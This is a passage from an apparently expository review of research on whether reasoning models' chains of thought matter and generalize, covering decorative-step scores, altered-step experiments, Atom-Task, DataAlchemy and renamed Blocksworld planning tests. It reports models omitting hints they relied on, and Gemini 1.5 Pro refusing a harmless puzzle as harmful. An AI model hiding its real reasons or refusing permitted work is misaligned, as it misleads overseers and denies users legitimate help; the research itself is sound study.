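Replacing or shuffling whole chains cannot show which steps matter, so in *Can Aha Moments be Fake?*, Zhao, Sun and colleagues (2025) scored each step separately in chains from open models. Their work is probably the best evidence for Mitchell's point about useless text.

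They forced the model to answer immediately after a step, with the step either intact (*s*) or with its numbers changed by up to three (*s′*). They did this with the earlier steps intact (*C*) and again with the numbers in those steps changed too (*C′*). If *y* is the answer the model reached with its full chain, the score is

½ |*P*(*y* | *C*, *s*) − *P*(*y* | *C*, *s′*)| + ½ |*P*(*y* | *C′*, *s*) − *P*(*y* | *C′*, *s′*)|

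The second half accounts for steps that may look unimportant only because earlier steps already contain the same information. Zhao, Sun and colleagues call a step "decorative" if it scores 0.005 or less, meaning that altering it shifts the probability of the answer by no more than half a percentage point on average. On MATH, a set of competition problems, nearly 60% of steps were decorative for Qwen3.6-35B, about 35% for Kimi K2.6 and nearly 30% for Nemotron 3 Super.

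Some of these steps are redundant. In one chain, the model finds that the side of an octagon is 4.14 inches, then writes "Wait", recalculates the length to more decimal places and gets 4.14 again.

However, the score probably overstates how many steps are decorative. An early step in a long calculation may be essential, but if the model has to answer straight after it, it may be unable to finish the calculation. The probability of the final answer is then close to zero whether the step is right or wrong, and so is the score. This would help explain why later steps tend to score higher.

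Experiments that delete steps have a similar problem. Nemotron 3 Super kept most of its accuracy when researchers removed the lowest-scoring half of its steps and asked it to answer from the rest. But the remaining steps may contain the results of the deleted ones, and the model might not have been able to write the remaining steps without the full chain.

A training experiment avoids this problem. The team fine-tuned a smaller model, Nemotron 3 Nano, on 300 shortened chains and let it solve new problems by itself. Its average chain on MATH fell from 732 tokens to 488, and it still solved 88% of the problems. So about a third of the text it used to write wasn't needed for its accuracy on that test.

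Other ways of measuring importance can also miss steps that matter. *Thought Anchors* (2025) has models regenerate their chains from individual sentences, and finds that sentences expressing plans or uncertainty affect the outcome more than calculations do. But a model that redoes a calculation will often get the same number, so the calculation can have little measured influence even if every later step uses its result.

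### Altering a step and letting the model continue

In *From Decorative to Load-Bearing*, Jia and Mu (2026) tested more directly whether the content of the steps matters. They took questions that Google's Gemma 2 9B had answered correctly in several steps, changed one step to make it wrong, deleted everything after it and had the model continue from there.

Altering a number or an operator in the written steps led to a wrong answer in only 3.9% of cases on the school word problems of GSM8K, but in 64.5% on a harder set of multi-step arithmetic problems. Llama 3.1 8B showed the same pattern, with about 12% on GSM8K and about 78% on the harder set. Adding one to a number led to wrong answers about as often as more than doubling it.

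The model may have used its chain on easy problems despite the low figure. It could keep writing after the altered step, so it may have put the correct number in the next line and continued from there. The high figure for hard problems is also inconclusive, because an unexpected change could cause a wrong answer even if the model did not follow the altered number.

The evidence that written steps matter is more convincing if the answer changes in the way the altered step implies, as when changing "llap" to "llop" leads to "plol". *Chain-of-Thought Tokens are Computer Program Variables* (2025) describes a test of this kind, which replaced one intermediate number in a model's working. The later steps changed to match, and the final answer often did too. Storing the intermediate results in special tokens that people could not read did not obviously harm accuracy, so the model needed the values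 but did not need them in readable text.

A model can also follow a written result that it did not need. *How Post-Training Influences Verbalized Algorithmic Computation in Language Models* (2026) includes ten arithmetic problems that the tested models answered correctly without a chain of thought. When given another model's reasoning that led to a wrong answer, they gave that wrong answer on all ten. The supplied reasoning was complete except for the final answer, so the models had little opportunity to redo the calculation. Gemma had more opportunity to do so, which may be one reason it so rarely followed a mistake on easy problems.

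Training also affects how often altered steps change the answer. Jia and Mu tested a 7-billion-weight reasoning model trained on DeepSeek-R1's output. On BIG-Bench Hard, a varied set of difficult reasoning tasks, altered steps led it to a wrong answer 17% of the time, compared with 41% for Gemma and 66% for Llama. It often seemed to correct the mistake, although the split between corrected and ignored mistakes depended heavily on the instructions Jia and Mu gave to the language model that classified the responses. A model that corrects a mistake must have read the step, even though its answer does not change.

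None of Jia and Mu's models had more than 9 billion parameters, so the percentages may be very different for the strongest models. Jia and Mu also measured difficulty by how often a model gets a kind of question right. A larger model may be able to do a task without written steps even if a smaller model needs them.

### Questions that need the chain

Boppana and colleagues found the same dependence on difficulty in much larger models, without altering the text. They compared MMLU-Redux, whose questions mostly require recall, with GPQA-Diamond, whose graduate-level science questions often take several steps. On the recall questions, probes could predict the final answer of DeepSeek-R1 and GPT-OSS with high accuracy from the start of the chain. A second language model that read only the text could not predict it until much later. The answer was in effect fixed early, while the text continued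 as though it were still undecided.

On the science questions, the probes started near chance and improved as the chain went on. For R1, the average difference between the rates at which the probes and the text reader improved was 0.417 on recall questions but only 0.012 on science questions. The two averages were closer for GPT-OSS, at 0.435 and 0.227.

Stopping the models as soon as a probe was confident cut token use by up to 80% on the recall questions but only about 30% on the science questions, with similar accuracy. The need for a chain also depended on the model. On the recall questions, a probe could read the answer early in the chain of the full 671-billion-weight R1, but the probe for a 1.5-billion-weight version started near chance and improved sharply only in the second half of the chain.

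A chain may contain both text the model needs and padding. *Beyond the Commitment Boundary* (2026) uses probes to find the point where a model has committed to its answer, and cuts the chain there. Cutting every chain at a fixed point lost more accuracy on unfamiliar test sets, especially on the difficult AIME 2025 mathematics competition. Text after the boundary may be padding, but the model may have needed the earlier text to settle on an answer.

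Each word of a chain adds information to the context, but it also gives the model another forward pass, as a filler dot would. Probes cannot show which of these caused the improvement, so the altered-step experiments are better evidence that models use the content. The probes do show that the answer on hard questions develops during the chain.

### An incomplete account that still carries results

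Whether the written steps reflect the model's computation is a separate question from whether the answer depends on them. Suppose a model writes that 48 × 7 = 336 and then adds 960. It may have found 336 by a shortcut it never mentions, so the chain is an incomplete account of the computation. But if the next step takes 336 from the context, changing the written number to 346 would change the sum.

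The same applies to more serious omissions. In research that Brauer and colleagues review, experimenters put hints in prompts, and reasoning models that relied on a hint often mentioned it less than 20% of the time. Someone reading a chain that omits the hint would miss the real reason for the answer. The model might still use other results in the chain, or it might have written them only to justify an answer it already had. Researchers can find out which by altering those results and seeing whether the answer changes, but not by reading the chain alone.

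Written intermediate results matter most when a task requires more serial steps than a model can carry out in one forward pass. Researchers can test whether the model depends on these results by removing them from the chain of thought.

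## Can a model carry out chains of steps it was never trained on?

A model that reads back its written results and builds on them should be able to chain familiar operations in sequences that never appeared in its training. Two controlled studies tested this with very similar tasks, and their results seem to contradict each other. In both, a model applies a series of simple operations to a string of letters and writes down the string after each one. In one study, a model trained on chains of three operations got 79% of nine-operation chains right, but in the other, models trained on some pairs of operations got almost nothing right on a new pair.

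### From single steps to a whole chain

Suppose a model has seen examples of every step that a task needs, but never the whole task. Liang, Yuan and Zhou (2026), in *Understanding the Out-of-Distribution Generalization of Chain-of-Thought Reasoning in LLMs*, prove that its error on the task is at most a constant times the sum of its errors on the steps:

*R*<sub>chain</sub> ≤ (*Bk* / ln 2) × (*R*<sub>1</sub> + *R*<sub>2</sub> + … + *R<sub>T</sub>*)

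Here *T* is the number of steps and *k* is the number of tokens the model writes at each step. *R*<sub>chain</sub> is the expected loss on the final answer when the model works from its own written steps. *R<sub>i</sub>* is the expected loss on step *i* when everything before that step is correct. The loss on a token is −ln *p*, where *p* is the probability the model gave to the right token, and the loss on a step is the average over its *k* tokens. *B* is a cap that keeps one very bad guess from making the loss infinite.

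The proof bounds the chance that the first mistake happens at each step. Until the model makes a mistake, its chain is identical to the correct one, so the first mistake happens in a state from a correct chain, the kind that training covered. The model always writes its most probable token, so a wrong token must have been at least as probable as the right one, which therefore had a probability of at most ½. That means a loss of at least ln 2 on the token, or (ln 2)/*k* when averaged over the step. The chance of a first mistake at step *i* is therefore at most *k*/ln 2 times *R<sub>i</sub>*. Adding up these chances, and assuming the maximum loss *B* whenever there is a mistake, gives the bound.

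The constant does not depend on the number of steps, but the sum usually grows as steps are added. Liang and colleagues construct a task where this growth is unavoidable, because one mistake spoils every later step. If each step has a 1% chance of going wrong, about 10% of ten-step chains fail. The bound is also too loose to predict a score, because the constant is at least 40 when each step has 20 tokens.

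A second result is that, with *n* training examples of each step, the possible gap between the training loss and the true loss, summed over the *T* steps, is proportional to √(*T*/*n*). Analyzing each step separately would give a possible gap proportional to *T*/√*n*. Going from four steps to sixteen therefore doubles the possible gap instead of quadrupling it. The gap grows more slowly because the model uses the same weights at every step, so all the examples help to train one predictor.

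Both results assume that the model has trained on the same kinds of state that the new task will produce. The state includes everything the model can read, not only the current string, so a model can have trained on an operation without having seen the kind of text in which it now appears. When training states differ from those in the new task, the bound needs an extra term for each step, equal to the largest change in expected loss that the difference could cause, and the theorem guarantees very little if that term is large.

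### Atom-Task: from three operations to nine

Liang and colleagues tested their theory with a benchmark called Atom-Task, which uses strings of six Greek letters and five operations:

- Reverse turns the string around.
- Rotate moves the first letter to the end.
- Duplicate writes each letter twice.
- Deduplicate removes consecutive repeats.
- Substitute swaps letters in fixed pairs, such as α with β.

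For each operation, the model writes the list of operations still to be done, the current string, the new string and the shortened list. The team fine-tuned Qwen3-4B, a small open model from Alibaba, on 1,666 chains of three operations. They then tested it on 500 new chains of each length and averaged the results of three training runs.

| Operations in the chain | With written steps | Without written steps | Implied accuracy per written step |
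|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 99.3% | 75.9% | 99.8% |
| 5 | 95.7% | 30.2% | 99.1% |
| 7 | 88.9% | 11.0% | 98.3% |
| 9 | 79.3% | 5.1% | 97.5% |

The last column gives the accuracy per step that would produce each score in the second column if steps failed independently. At a constant 99.8% per step, the model would have got about 98% of nine-operation chains right, but it got only about 79% right. Longer chains therefore reduce accuracy by more than errors accumulating at a constant rate would. Differences in difficulty between problems cannot explain this. They would raise the implied accuracy per step as chains get longer, because easy problems would make up a growing share of the successes.

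The theorem still holds, because its step errors refer to the states that a nine-operation problem produces. Some of those states are new to the model. A model trained on chains of three operations has never seen a list of nine, but it has to copy that list with one item removed. The Duplicate operation also doubles the length of the string and can occur more times in a longer chain, so some strings are probably longer than any in training. Breaking down the errors by string length and list length would show how much each matters.

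Even so, accuracy declines gradually. This model still got most chains right at three times the training length, whereas the retrieval hypothesis predicts a collapse soon after the training length. A worked example in the prompt helped somewhat; without it, accuracy on seven operations was 82.5%.

Training on shorter chains helped Qwen3-4B carry out longer ones. After training on 5,000 single operations and no chains, it got 91.8% of three-operation chains right but only 22.3% of nine-operation chains. Of the three training sets compared, a mixture of three- and five-operation chains worked best, with 90.4% on nine-operation chains, even though its five-operation chains never used more than two different operations. All three sets contained about the same total number of steps, so the improvement came from how the steps were arranged.

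### Operations that training showed only on their own

The three-operation training set probably contained most of the 125 possible sequences of three, so it tests longer chains more than new combinations. To test new combinations more strictly, Liang and colleagues made five more training sets. In each set, one operation appeared only by itself, never in a chain. Each set had 4,000 single operations, 600 chains of three and 400 chains of five.

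With written steps, the five resulting models averaged 85.4% accuracy on chains of seven operations and 76.3% on chains of nine. Accuracy on nine-operation chains was lowest, at 66.7%, when duplicate was left out. When reverse was left out, the model got 87.1% of nine-operation chains right with written steps and 5.5% without them.

These averages may include some test chains that do not use the missing operation. If the test picks operations at random, about 13% of nine-operation chains would not contain it. Even if the models got all of those right, they must have got about 73% of the others right. So they could use an operation in a chain after seeing it only on its own.

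The team then shortened the written steps by leaving out the remaining operations and the string each step starts from. Average accuracy on seven operations fell from 85.4% to 67.6%, but on three operations it fell only from 96.9% to 95.6%. They conclude that each written state must contain all the information needed for the next step.

However, the question still lists all the operations, so the shortened format keeps that information. The model only has to work out its place in the list, which is harder when the list is long. The size of the effect is also uncertain. For the model that had never seen substitute in a chain, results on seven operations varied between training runs with a standard deviation of 20 percentage points.

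### DataAlchemy: a new pair of familiar operations

Zhao and colleagues, whose bound on test loss appeared in the first section, found much worse performance. They trained small models from scratch in an artificial setting called DataAlchemy, which has two main operations. The letter shift replaces each letter with the one 13 places later in the alphabet, so APPL becomes NCCY. Rotation moves the first letter to the end, so APPL becomes PPLA.

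Each problem in the main experiment applies two operations, which allows four pairs: shift–shift, shift–rotation, rotation–shift and rotation–rotation. The models wrote every chain perfectly on pairs from their training. Models trained on three of the pairs and tested on the fourth got 0.01% of the chains right.

Even that 0.01% was luck, because shifting and rotating have the same effect on some strings. For example, both turn ANAN into NANA. Only 26 of the 456,976 possible four-letter strings have this property, or about 0.006%, which rounds to the models' score.

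On the missing pair, the models always wrote the first step correctly but almost always gave a wrong answer, because they then applied the other operation instead of repeating the first. For example, a model trained only on shift–rotation had to shift HUSP twice. It correctly wrote UHFC, but then put down rotation as the remaining operation and answered HFCU. The right answer was HUSP, because two shifts of 13 places return every letter to the original.

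By contrast, models trained only on shift–rotation and tested on rotation–shift got every answer right but every written step wrong. The order of these two operations does not affect the result, so the models could apply them in the order they had learned and still reach the right answer. When the researchers used rotation and reversal, whose order does matter, models trained on one order got both the steps and the answers wrong on the other.

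These errors fit the retrieval hypothesis well. The models seem to have replaced an unfamiliar pair with the most similar pair they knew.

But the training data also made this shortcut completely reliable. If shift–shift is the missing pair, every training chain that starts with a shift continues with a rotation. A model can ignore the second operation's name in those chains without ever making a mistake in training, so nothing teaches it to read the name. Atom-Task has five operations, and its training chains were probably varied enough that any operation could follow any other, so a model that did not read the list would often have been wrong.

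This also shows how the theorem about steps can be true without helping in DataAlchemy. Suppose a model has trained on the other three pairs and has to shift HUSP twice. After writing UHFC, it has to shift one string once, which it has practised many times as the second half of rotation–shift. But its context also contains the original question, with two shifts in a row, which it has never seen. The step is familiar only if the model has learned to ignore the question at that point.

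### Larger models and a few new examples

In *Is chain-of-thought AI reasoning a mirage?*, the blogger Goedecke argues that these experiments are too simple to support broad conclusions about reasoning models, partly because the model was so small. He says it had about 600,000 parameters, while real reasoning models only became possible once language models were large enough to keep track of several possible solutions.

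However, Zhao and colleagues found the same pattern in larger models of up to 3 billion parameters, which they trained from scratch. They also fine-tuned two models already trained on ordinary text, Llama 3 8B and Qwen3-14B. Both scored 100% on familiar pairs of operations, but on a new pair made of familiar operations, Llama scored 8.5% and Qwen scored 0.01%. After training on chains of two operations, neither model could reliably do three, and both scored zero on single operations.

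The failure on single operations suggests that the models had learned a rigid template. In another example, a model trained only on double shifts had to shift AABD once. The correct answer was NNOQ, but the model wrote eight letters of working, added a second shift and answered AABD. Models trained on four-letter strings also got every problem with three or five letters wrong, and they sometimes gave a four-letter answer to a five-letter problem.

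Size is therefore not a good explanation for the failures. But fine-tuning taught the larger models to answer in DataAlchemy's rigid format, without the exploration and self-correction of a normal reasoning model. The results show what these models learned from very narrow training, but not what the same models could do if a prompt explained the two operations in English.

Goedecke also argues that the task is computation rather than reasoning, because the model never has to choose between approaches or backtrack. This is fair, but it applies equally to Atom-Task. It also does not make the failure less important, since a model that cannot follow a fixed list of operations would have trouble with the calculations inside a harder problem.

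Finally, he objects that the researchers say models fall short of principled reasoning without testing whether people do better. People also rely on templates, get distracted by irrelevant details and do badly outside their own field. A human comparison would help settle whether "mirage" is the right word, but it would not help explain why one model can manage nine operations while another cannot manage a new pair.

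The failures were easy to repair. When Zhao and colleagues added data from the unseen task, about 1.5 examples in every 10,000 were enough for the models to learn it quickly. They call this a patch that slightly widens the range of problems the model has trained on. But so few examples are unlikely to teach a complicated skill from nothing. When the new task combines two familiar operations, the model probably already knows how to do both and only has to learn to follow the second instruction.

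### Why the mirage theorems do not predict failure

Zhao and colleagues support their experiments with two mathematical results, but neither predicts when a chain of thought will fail. Their bound on test loss, from the first section, rules nothing out when the test problems could not have occurred in training, and it stops being useful well before that. Once Δ, the distance between the training and test distributions, reaches ½, the bound's term 2*B*Δ is at least *B*, the largest possible loss.

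The factor of 2 is unnecessary because the loss is always between 0 and *B*. Without it, the bound would stay informative for distances closer to 1, but it still wouldn't help with a pair of operations that never occurs in training. More fundamentally, an upper bound on the loss cannot show that the loss will be high. This is also true of Liang and colleagues' bound, but that bound measures novelty one step at a time, so it can still be useful when the chain as a whole is new.

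The other result is that the chance of success falls exponentially as a problem becomes more novel. The paper measures novelty as a weighted count of unseen letters, operations and combinations. The proof assumes that each unseen item multiplies the chance of success by some fixed factor below 1. If the factor is 0.0001, the model fails almost completely, and if it is 0.99, its performance hardly drops. The result therefore fits Atom-Task and DataAlchemy equally well. The paper also mistakenly says the decline begins beyond a positive threshold, but the formula in the proof makes that threshold zero or negative.

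### Two facts, then three

Yao, Ren and colleagues (2025), in *Compositional Generalization from Learned Skills via CoT Training*, got a much better result from small models trained from scratch. Their data described 2,000 made-up entities linked by 200 kinds of relation. Training included every fact on its own, but the two-hop training questions left out 5% of them. The test used two-hop questions built from those held-out facts.

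A model that had to answer directly never learned to combine the left-out facts, even after millions of training steps. A model with only two layers got 99.4% of these questions right when its training included the written middle term, so this kind of combination does not require pretraining.

It is less clear whether the combinations of relations were new. The paper describes the test combinations as coming from a separate set of relation types, but its description of data generation includes only a split between facts. The main experiment had about 274,000 two-hop training questions and 40,000 possible pairs of relations, or roughly seven questions per pair. If the split was random, the model had probably seen most of the pairs, and only the combinations of facts were new. DataAlchemy's missing pair would then be the harder test, because the sequence of instructions is new.

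The same approach failed on longer chains. After training on one-hop and two-hop questions, the model could not answer three-hop questions. Yao and colleagues then split each three-hop question into two overlapping two-hop questions and counted the original question as correct if the model got both right. The model did well on this version, so it could do every part of the task but had not learned to continue beyond two hops. When they added three-hop questions to the training data, accuracy rose above 90%, including on questions built from the left-out facts.

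Researchers had seen a similar effect with SCAN, a test Brenden Lake and Marco Baroni introduced in 2018. In SCAN, a model must translate commands such as "jump twice and walk" into sequences of actions. In one version, models are trained on commands with short action sequences and tested on commands with longer ones. The neural networks of the time did badly on it.

Zhou, Schärli and colleagues (2022) largely solved SCAN in *Least-to-Most Prompting Enables Complex Reasoning in Large Language Models*. Their method has the model break a long command into shorter ones, then translate these in order with its earlier translations in the context. Using 14 examples in its prompts, an OpenAI model for writing code got at least 99% right, compared with 16% for ordinary chain-of-thought prompting. As with the three-hop questions, the model could handle the parts but needed help dividing up the problem.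 The model had been trained on a vast amount of text and code, so this does not show that a model could learn to combine commands from SCAN alone.

### How complete the written steps need to be

A chain can also fail because its steps skip too much of the working. Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond In-Distribution Success*, varied how much of the working appeared in the training data. In one task, the model had to find the length of the longest increasing subsequence in a list of numbers. For 3, 1, 4, 2, 5, the answer is three, because the longest subsequences that keep rising, such as 3, 4, 5, contain three numbers. In another task, the model had to count the routes along a row of squares, moving one, two or three squares at a time and avoiding forbidden squares.

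| Task | Training lengths | Test length | Direct answer: familiar / new length | Written steps: familiar / new length |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Increasing subsequence | 4 and 16 | 10 | 97% / 14% | 99.5% / 75% |
| Counting routes | 20 and 40 | 30 | 83% / 21% | 100% / 81% |

The scores for written steps are probably a little harsh in comparison, because the model also had to get the intermediate results right.

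The new lengths fall between the training lengths, so these tasks do not test whether a model can manage longer chains. They do show that direct answering can fail even between those lengths. A model that is almost perfect on lists of 4 and 16 numbers gets only 14% right on lists of 10. Even with 10 million training examples, models that answered directly reached only about 30% accuracy on new lengths.

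Models also did worse on new lengths when Wang and colleagues randomly deleted steps from the training chains, leaving only 30% or 50% of them. When a step is missing, the model has to do two or more operations at once, so it loses part of the benefit of writing them down. The complete chains also copied the relevant earlier results into each new step, so the model did not have to search far back in the text for them.

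Errors in the training chains can also reduce accuracy, depending on the task. In Yao and colleagues' experiments, putting a wrong middle term in 5% of the two-hop training chains cut accuracy on the left-out facts from 99.4% to 51.3%. Putting a wrong final answer in 5% of the chains lowered it only to 97.8%. Liang and colleagues damaged up to 20% of the written steps in Atom-Task and saw no clear effect.

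This may be because the model learns the same rule from every correct use of "reverse", so a few bad examples do not matter much. A fact about one entity appears in far fewer examples, so a single false statement can do more damage. Qwen3-4B had also been trained on ordinary text before the damaged steps, which may have made it more robust.

Both teams also fine-tuned ordinary language models on school mathematics, where written steps helped a great deal. In Yao and colleagues' test, Llama 3.1 8B scored 33% on GSM8K before fine-tuning. Fine-tuning raised its score to 74% when the training answers included written steps, but lowered it to 23% when they did not.

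These gains are weak evidence that models can carry out new chains of steps, because the training problems closely resembled the test problems. Some of the improvement may also come from learning the expected answer format. Before any fine-tuning, Qwen2.5-3B scored 14.6% in one team's test and 64.4% in the other's.

### What could explain the conflict

The clearest comparison is between Atom-Task and the larger models that Zhao and colleagues fine-tuned, since all of these models started with ordinary pretraining.

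| | Atom-Task | DataAlchemy |
|---|---|---|
| Starting model | Qwen3-4B | Llama 3 8B and Qwen3-14B |
| Number of operations | Five | Two in the main experiments |
| Training sequences | Probably most of the 125 sequences of three | At most three of the four pairs |
| Operations that change the string's length | Duplicate and deduplicate | None |
| What each written step records | Current string and remaining operations | Current string and remaining operation |
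| Examples processed in fine-tuning | About 5,000 | About 3 million |
| Accuracy on new sequences | 79% on nine operations | 8.5% and 0.01% on a new pair |

*Pretraining* cannot be the whole explanation, because the larger DataAlchemy models were pretrained and still failed. The small models that learned to combine facts succeeded without it. Pretraining may still have helped in Atom-Task, since Qwen3-4B had very likely seen code that reverses strings or removes repeated letters. Training a model from scratch on Atom-Task would show how much it helped.

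A written step in DataAlchemy also contains the current string and the remaining operation, yet the models failed, so recording the state does not distinguish the two studies either. Atom-Task shows that a fuller record helps with long chains, but a record is only useful if the model has learned to follow it.

*Practice with single operations* was not necessary for longer chains, because the model in the first Atom-Task table had trained only on chains of three. It may matter more for new combinations. The Atom-Task models that used an operation in a chain for the first time had already practised it alone, while the DataAlchemy models that failed on a new pair had practised operations only in pairs. Nobody has tested whether adding single operations to DataAlchemy's training would help its models handle new pairs.

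*The variety of training chains* seems the most likely explanation. With only two operations and one pair held out, a model can score perfectly in training without reading every instruction, and its mistakes suggest that it learned to do this. More varied training helped in several experiments. Mixing chains of three and five operations raised Atom-Task accuracy on nine operations from 79% to 90%, and adding three-hop questions to the training data let a model answer new three-hop questions. In DataAlchemy, models handled strings of new lengths better when the researchers packed the training text in a way that exposed the models to more lengths.

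But none of these experiments varied only the number of possible combinations. Nobody has isolated the effect of the amount of fine-tuning either. The larger DataAlchemy models processed about 600 times as many examples as the Atom-Task model, and nearly all of those examples followed the same few patterns. That much repetition may have made the models less flexible, even if lighter training on the same pairs would not have.

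An experiment could separate these explanations by fine-tuning the same model on DataAlchemy with two, five and ten operations, keeping the number of examples constant and withholding one pair each time. If accuracy on the withheld pair rose with the number of operations, variety would be the likely cause. Repeating the experiment with less fine-tuning would show whether overtraining also contributes. All the models in these studies learned by copying worked examples, so the results may not apply to models trained with reinforcement learning, which could teach them to combine operations differently.

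## Can reasoning models plan when every familiar word has been replaced?

The experiments in the previous section required knowing what each model had trained on. With commercial reasoning models, researchers often replace the words in a familiar puzzle instead. If the models retrieve patterns tied to the usual words, they should do much worse on the reworded puzzle.

Most of these tests use planning puzzles, and the results have changed quickly. In 2023, GPT-4 solved about a third of a set of simple puzzles in ordinary words, but almost none after the familiar words were replaced. On much harder puzzles, Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro now solves 6% fewer when random strings replace the ordinary names.

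### The same puzzle in two vocabularies

The best-known of these puzzles is Blocksworld, which has a table, some coloured blocks and a hand that can hold one block at a time. The hand can pick up a block from the table, put it down, stack it on another block or unstack it. The model reads a starting arrangement and a goal, then writes a list of moves that leads from one to the other.

The Arizona State University group behind the maze experiments turned this into a test for language models. Valmeekam, Olmo and colleagues (2022), in *PlanBench*, provide the puzzle in ordinary words, in misleading words and in random strings. The version with misleading words is known as Mystery Blocksworld. Here is one of its four actions:

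| | Ordinary words | Misleading words |
|---|---|---|
| Action | Pick up a block | Attack an object |
| Must be true first | The block is clear (nothing is on it), the block is on the table, the hand is empty | "Province" and "planet" are true of the object, and "harmony" is true |
| Becomes true | The hand is holding the block | "Pain" is true of the object |
| Stops being true | The block is clear, the block is on the table, the hand is empty | "Province", "planet" and "harmony" |

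Suppose the blue block is on the orange one, and the goal is to have orange on blue. The shortest plan is to unstack blue from orange, put blue down, pick up orange and stack it on blue. In Mystery Blocksworld, with orange as object *a* and blue as object *b*, the same plan is to feast *b* from *a*, succumb *b*, attack *a* and overcome *a* from *b*. A longer plan also counts as correct if every move is legal and the last move reaches the goal.

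Debnath, Adedigba and Mallipeddi (2026) explain in *When Planning Problems Become Hard for LLMs* that renaming leaves every condition, effect, state and goal the same, along with the length of the shortest plan. A planner, a conventional program that searches for plans, does equally well on the original and renamed versions. The computer scientist Drew McDermott brought renamed puzzles into the International Planning Competition in 1998 to check that the competing planners did not depend on knowing a particular puzzle.

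Renaming stops a language model from relying on the usual meanings of "pick up" and "table." Misleading words add a second difficulty, because the normal meaning of "attack" conflicts with the definition in the prompt. The rules are the same in both versions, so a model that recognizes the problem despite the new names can still use what it has learned about stacking blocks.

### Near zero until o1

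Valmeekam, Sreedharan and colleagues (2023), in *On the Planning Abilities of Large Language Models*, tested GPT-4 on 600 tasks with three to five blocks. The prompt explained the rules in English but gave no worked example. GPT-4 solved 210 tasks when they were written in ordinary words, one when those words were replaced with misleading ones, and none when they were replaced with random strings. In a separate test, 39 of 50 people solved a task in ordinary words, but the researchers did not test people on the renamed versions.

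Writing out steps helped a little. GPT-4 solved 54 of the 600 tasks in misleading words when the example in the prompt recorded the state of the blocks before and after every move, compared with 26 when the example gave only the plan. GPT-3.5 usually replied that the task had no solution. Valmeekam and colleagues concluded that any planning ability these models had probably came from pattern matching, since changing names should not affect reasoning. *Chasing Progress, Not Perfection* (2024) describes a model that ignored the renamed actions and wrote its plan with the ordinary Blocksworld ones, a failure that fits this view especially well.

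Larger models did not fix the problem. *LLMs Still Can't Plan; Can LRMs?* (Valmeekam, Stechly and Kambhampati, September 2024) reported that no standard model had reached 5% on Mystery Blocksworld. Llama 3.1 405B did best on ordinary Blocksworld, with 62.6%, but solved only 5 of the 600 renamed tasks when given no worked example. Gemini 1.5 Pro refused to answer because it said doing so would be harmful, perhaps because of words like "attack" and "pain".

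They also gave GPT-4 a translation of the misleading words, but it solved only 10% of the tasks, compared with about 35% when the tasks used ordinary words from the start. A model that can both translate and plan should be able to translate the words and then plan.

OpenAI's o1-preview was the first model to do much better:

| Names | o1-preview | o1-mini | Average time for o1-preview |
|---|---|---|---|
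| Ordinary words | 97.8% | 56.6% | 40 seconds |
| Misleading words | 52.8% | 19.1% | 83 seconds |
| Random strings | 37.3% | 3.5% | 111 seconds |

The random-string score for o1-mini comes from *Planning in Strawberry Fields*, a follow-up by Valmeekam, Stechly and colleagues (2024). They also tested o1-preview on Logistics, a puzzle about delivering packages by truck and plane, where random strings cut its accuracy from 94% to 52%.

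These results partly support each side of the dispute. When the names were changed, o1-preview solved about half as many tasks, which means that it relied heavily on familiar words. But it also solved 224 tasks written in random strings, which patterns tied to the usual words cannot explain. Valmeekam and colleagues, who had described earlier models as approximate retrievers, wrote that OpenAI seemed to have trained o1 to be an "approximate reasoner".

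The scores on the two kinds of renamed tasks are hard to compare because the tasks with misleading words were in English, while those with random strings used a formal language. The researchers added the random strings because they suspected that the misleading version, which was already public, might be in o1's training data. They also suspected that o1-preview had a limit on how much it could write, which may have lowered its scores. With random strings, o1-preview misclassified 11.5% of solvable tasks as impossible, but none with ordinary names.

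### Harder puzzles and random strings

The strongest models now solve nearly all of the original test. *End-to-end PDDL Planning with Hardcoded and Dynamic Agents* (2025) reports that Gemini 3 Flash averaged about 97% on four PlanBench test sets, including Mystery Blocksworld and a renamed version of Logistics, with little variation between the sets. Not every recent model does this well. GPT-5.4 scored much lower on its own than as part of the paper's planning system.

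Corrêa, Pereira and Seipp (2025), in *Frontier Large Language Models Rival State-of-the-Art Planners*, therefore generated 360 harder tasks, 45 for each of eight puzzles from the 2023 planning competition. PlanBench's Blocksworld tasks have at most five blocks and need at most 16 moves. The new Blocksworld tasks have up to 477 blocks, and some plans run to more than 1,000 moves.

Each model received the rules and the task in PDDL, the formal language that planners take as input. The prompt also contained solved examples from two other puzzles and a checklist of common mistakes. The models had one attempt at each task and could not use tools, so they could not write a program to search for a plan. A program called VAL checked every answer. For comparison, the researchers gave three conventional planners up to 30 minutes per task. Two of these planners had won tracks of the 2023 competition.

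They then replaced every action, property and object name with a random string and tested the models again.

| Solver | Solved with ordinary names | Solved with random strings | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 245 | 231 | −6% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 233 | 203 | −13% |
| GPT-5 | 205 | 152 | −26% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 161 | 142 | −12% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 157 | 93 | −41% |
| GPT-4.1 | 20 | 0 | −100% |
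| GPT-3.5 | 0 | 0 | – |
| Scorpion Maidu (planner) | 234 | 234 | 0 |
| DecStar (planner) | 227 | 227 | 0 |
| LAMA (planner) | 204 | 204 | 0 |

Gemini 3.1 Pro beat all three planners when the tasks used ordinary names, and it still came within three tasks of the best planner when random strings replaced those names. GPT-4.1, a recent non-reasoning model, failed every renamed task.

A better planner can be more sensitive to names. GPT-5 solved far more tasks than Gemini 2.5 Pro in ordinary words, but it lost more than twice as large a share of its successes when the words were replaced. The effect also depends on the puzzle. Renaming reduced the number of tasks DeepSeek-R1 solved from 19 to 3 in Blocksworld, but only from 38 to 34 in Spanner, where an agent collects spanners and uses them to tighten nuts.

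Because each model had only one attempt per task, chance also affects the scores. When random strings replaced ordinary names, Gemini 3 Pro's score on Blocksworld rose from 35 tasks to 39, and Gemini 2.5 Pro's score on Spanner rose from 31 to 41. Chance could therefore explain part of Gemini 3.1 Pro's net loss of 14 tasks, but the losses of 53 for GPT-5 and 64 for DeepSeek-R1 are much too large to be due to chance.

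Several of the valid plans had more than 200 moves. A model that got each move right 99% of the time and never corrected a mistake would complete only about 13% of 200-move plans, so the best models must be considerably more reliable than that or good at catching their own mistakes. Some of this reliability comes from choosing simple methods. In Blocksworld, Gemini often put every block on the table and then built the goal from scratch, which takes extra moves but replaces search with a fixed procedure.

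### Did the model recognise the puzzles?

Blocksworld is decades old, and a model's training data very likely includes many solutions to it. If the model can identify a renamed puzzle as Blocksworld from the structure of its rules, it can retrieve a standard method and only has to write the answer in the new names. Success would then be weak evidence that the model can work from the rules alone.

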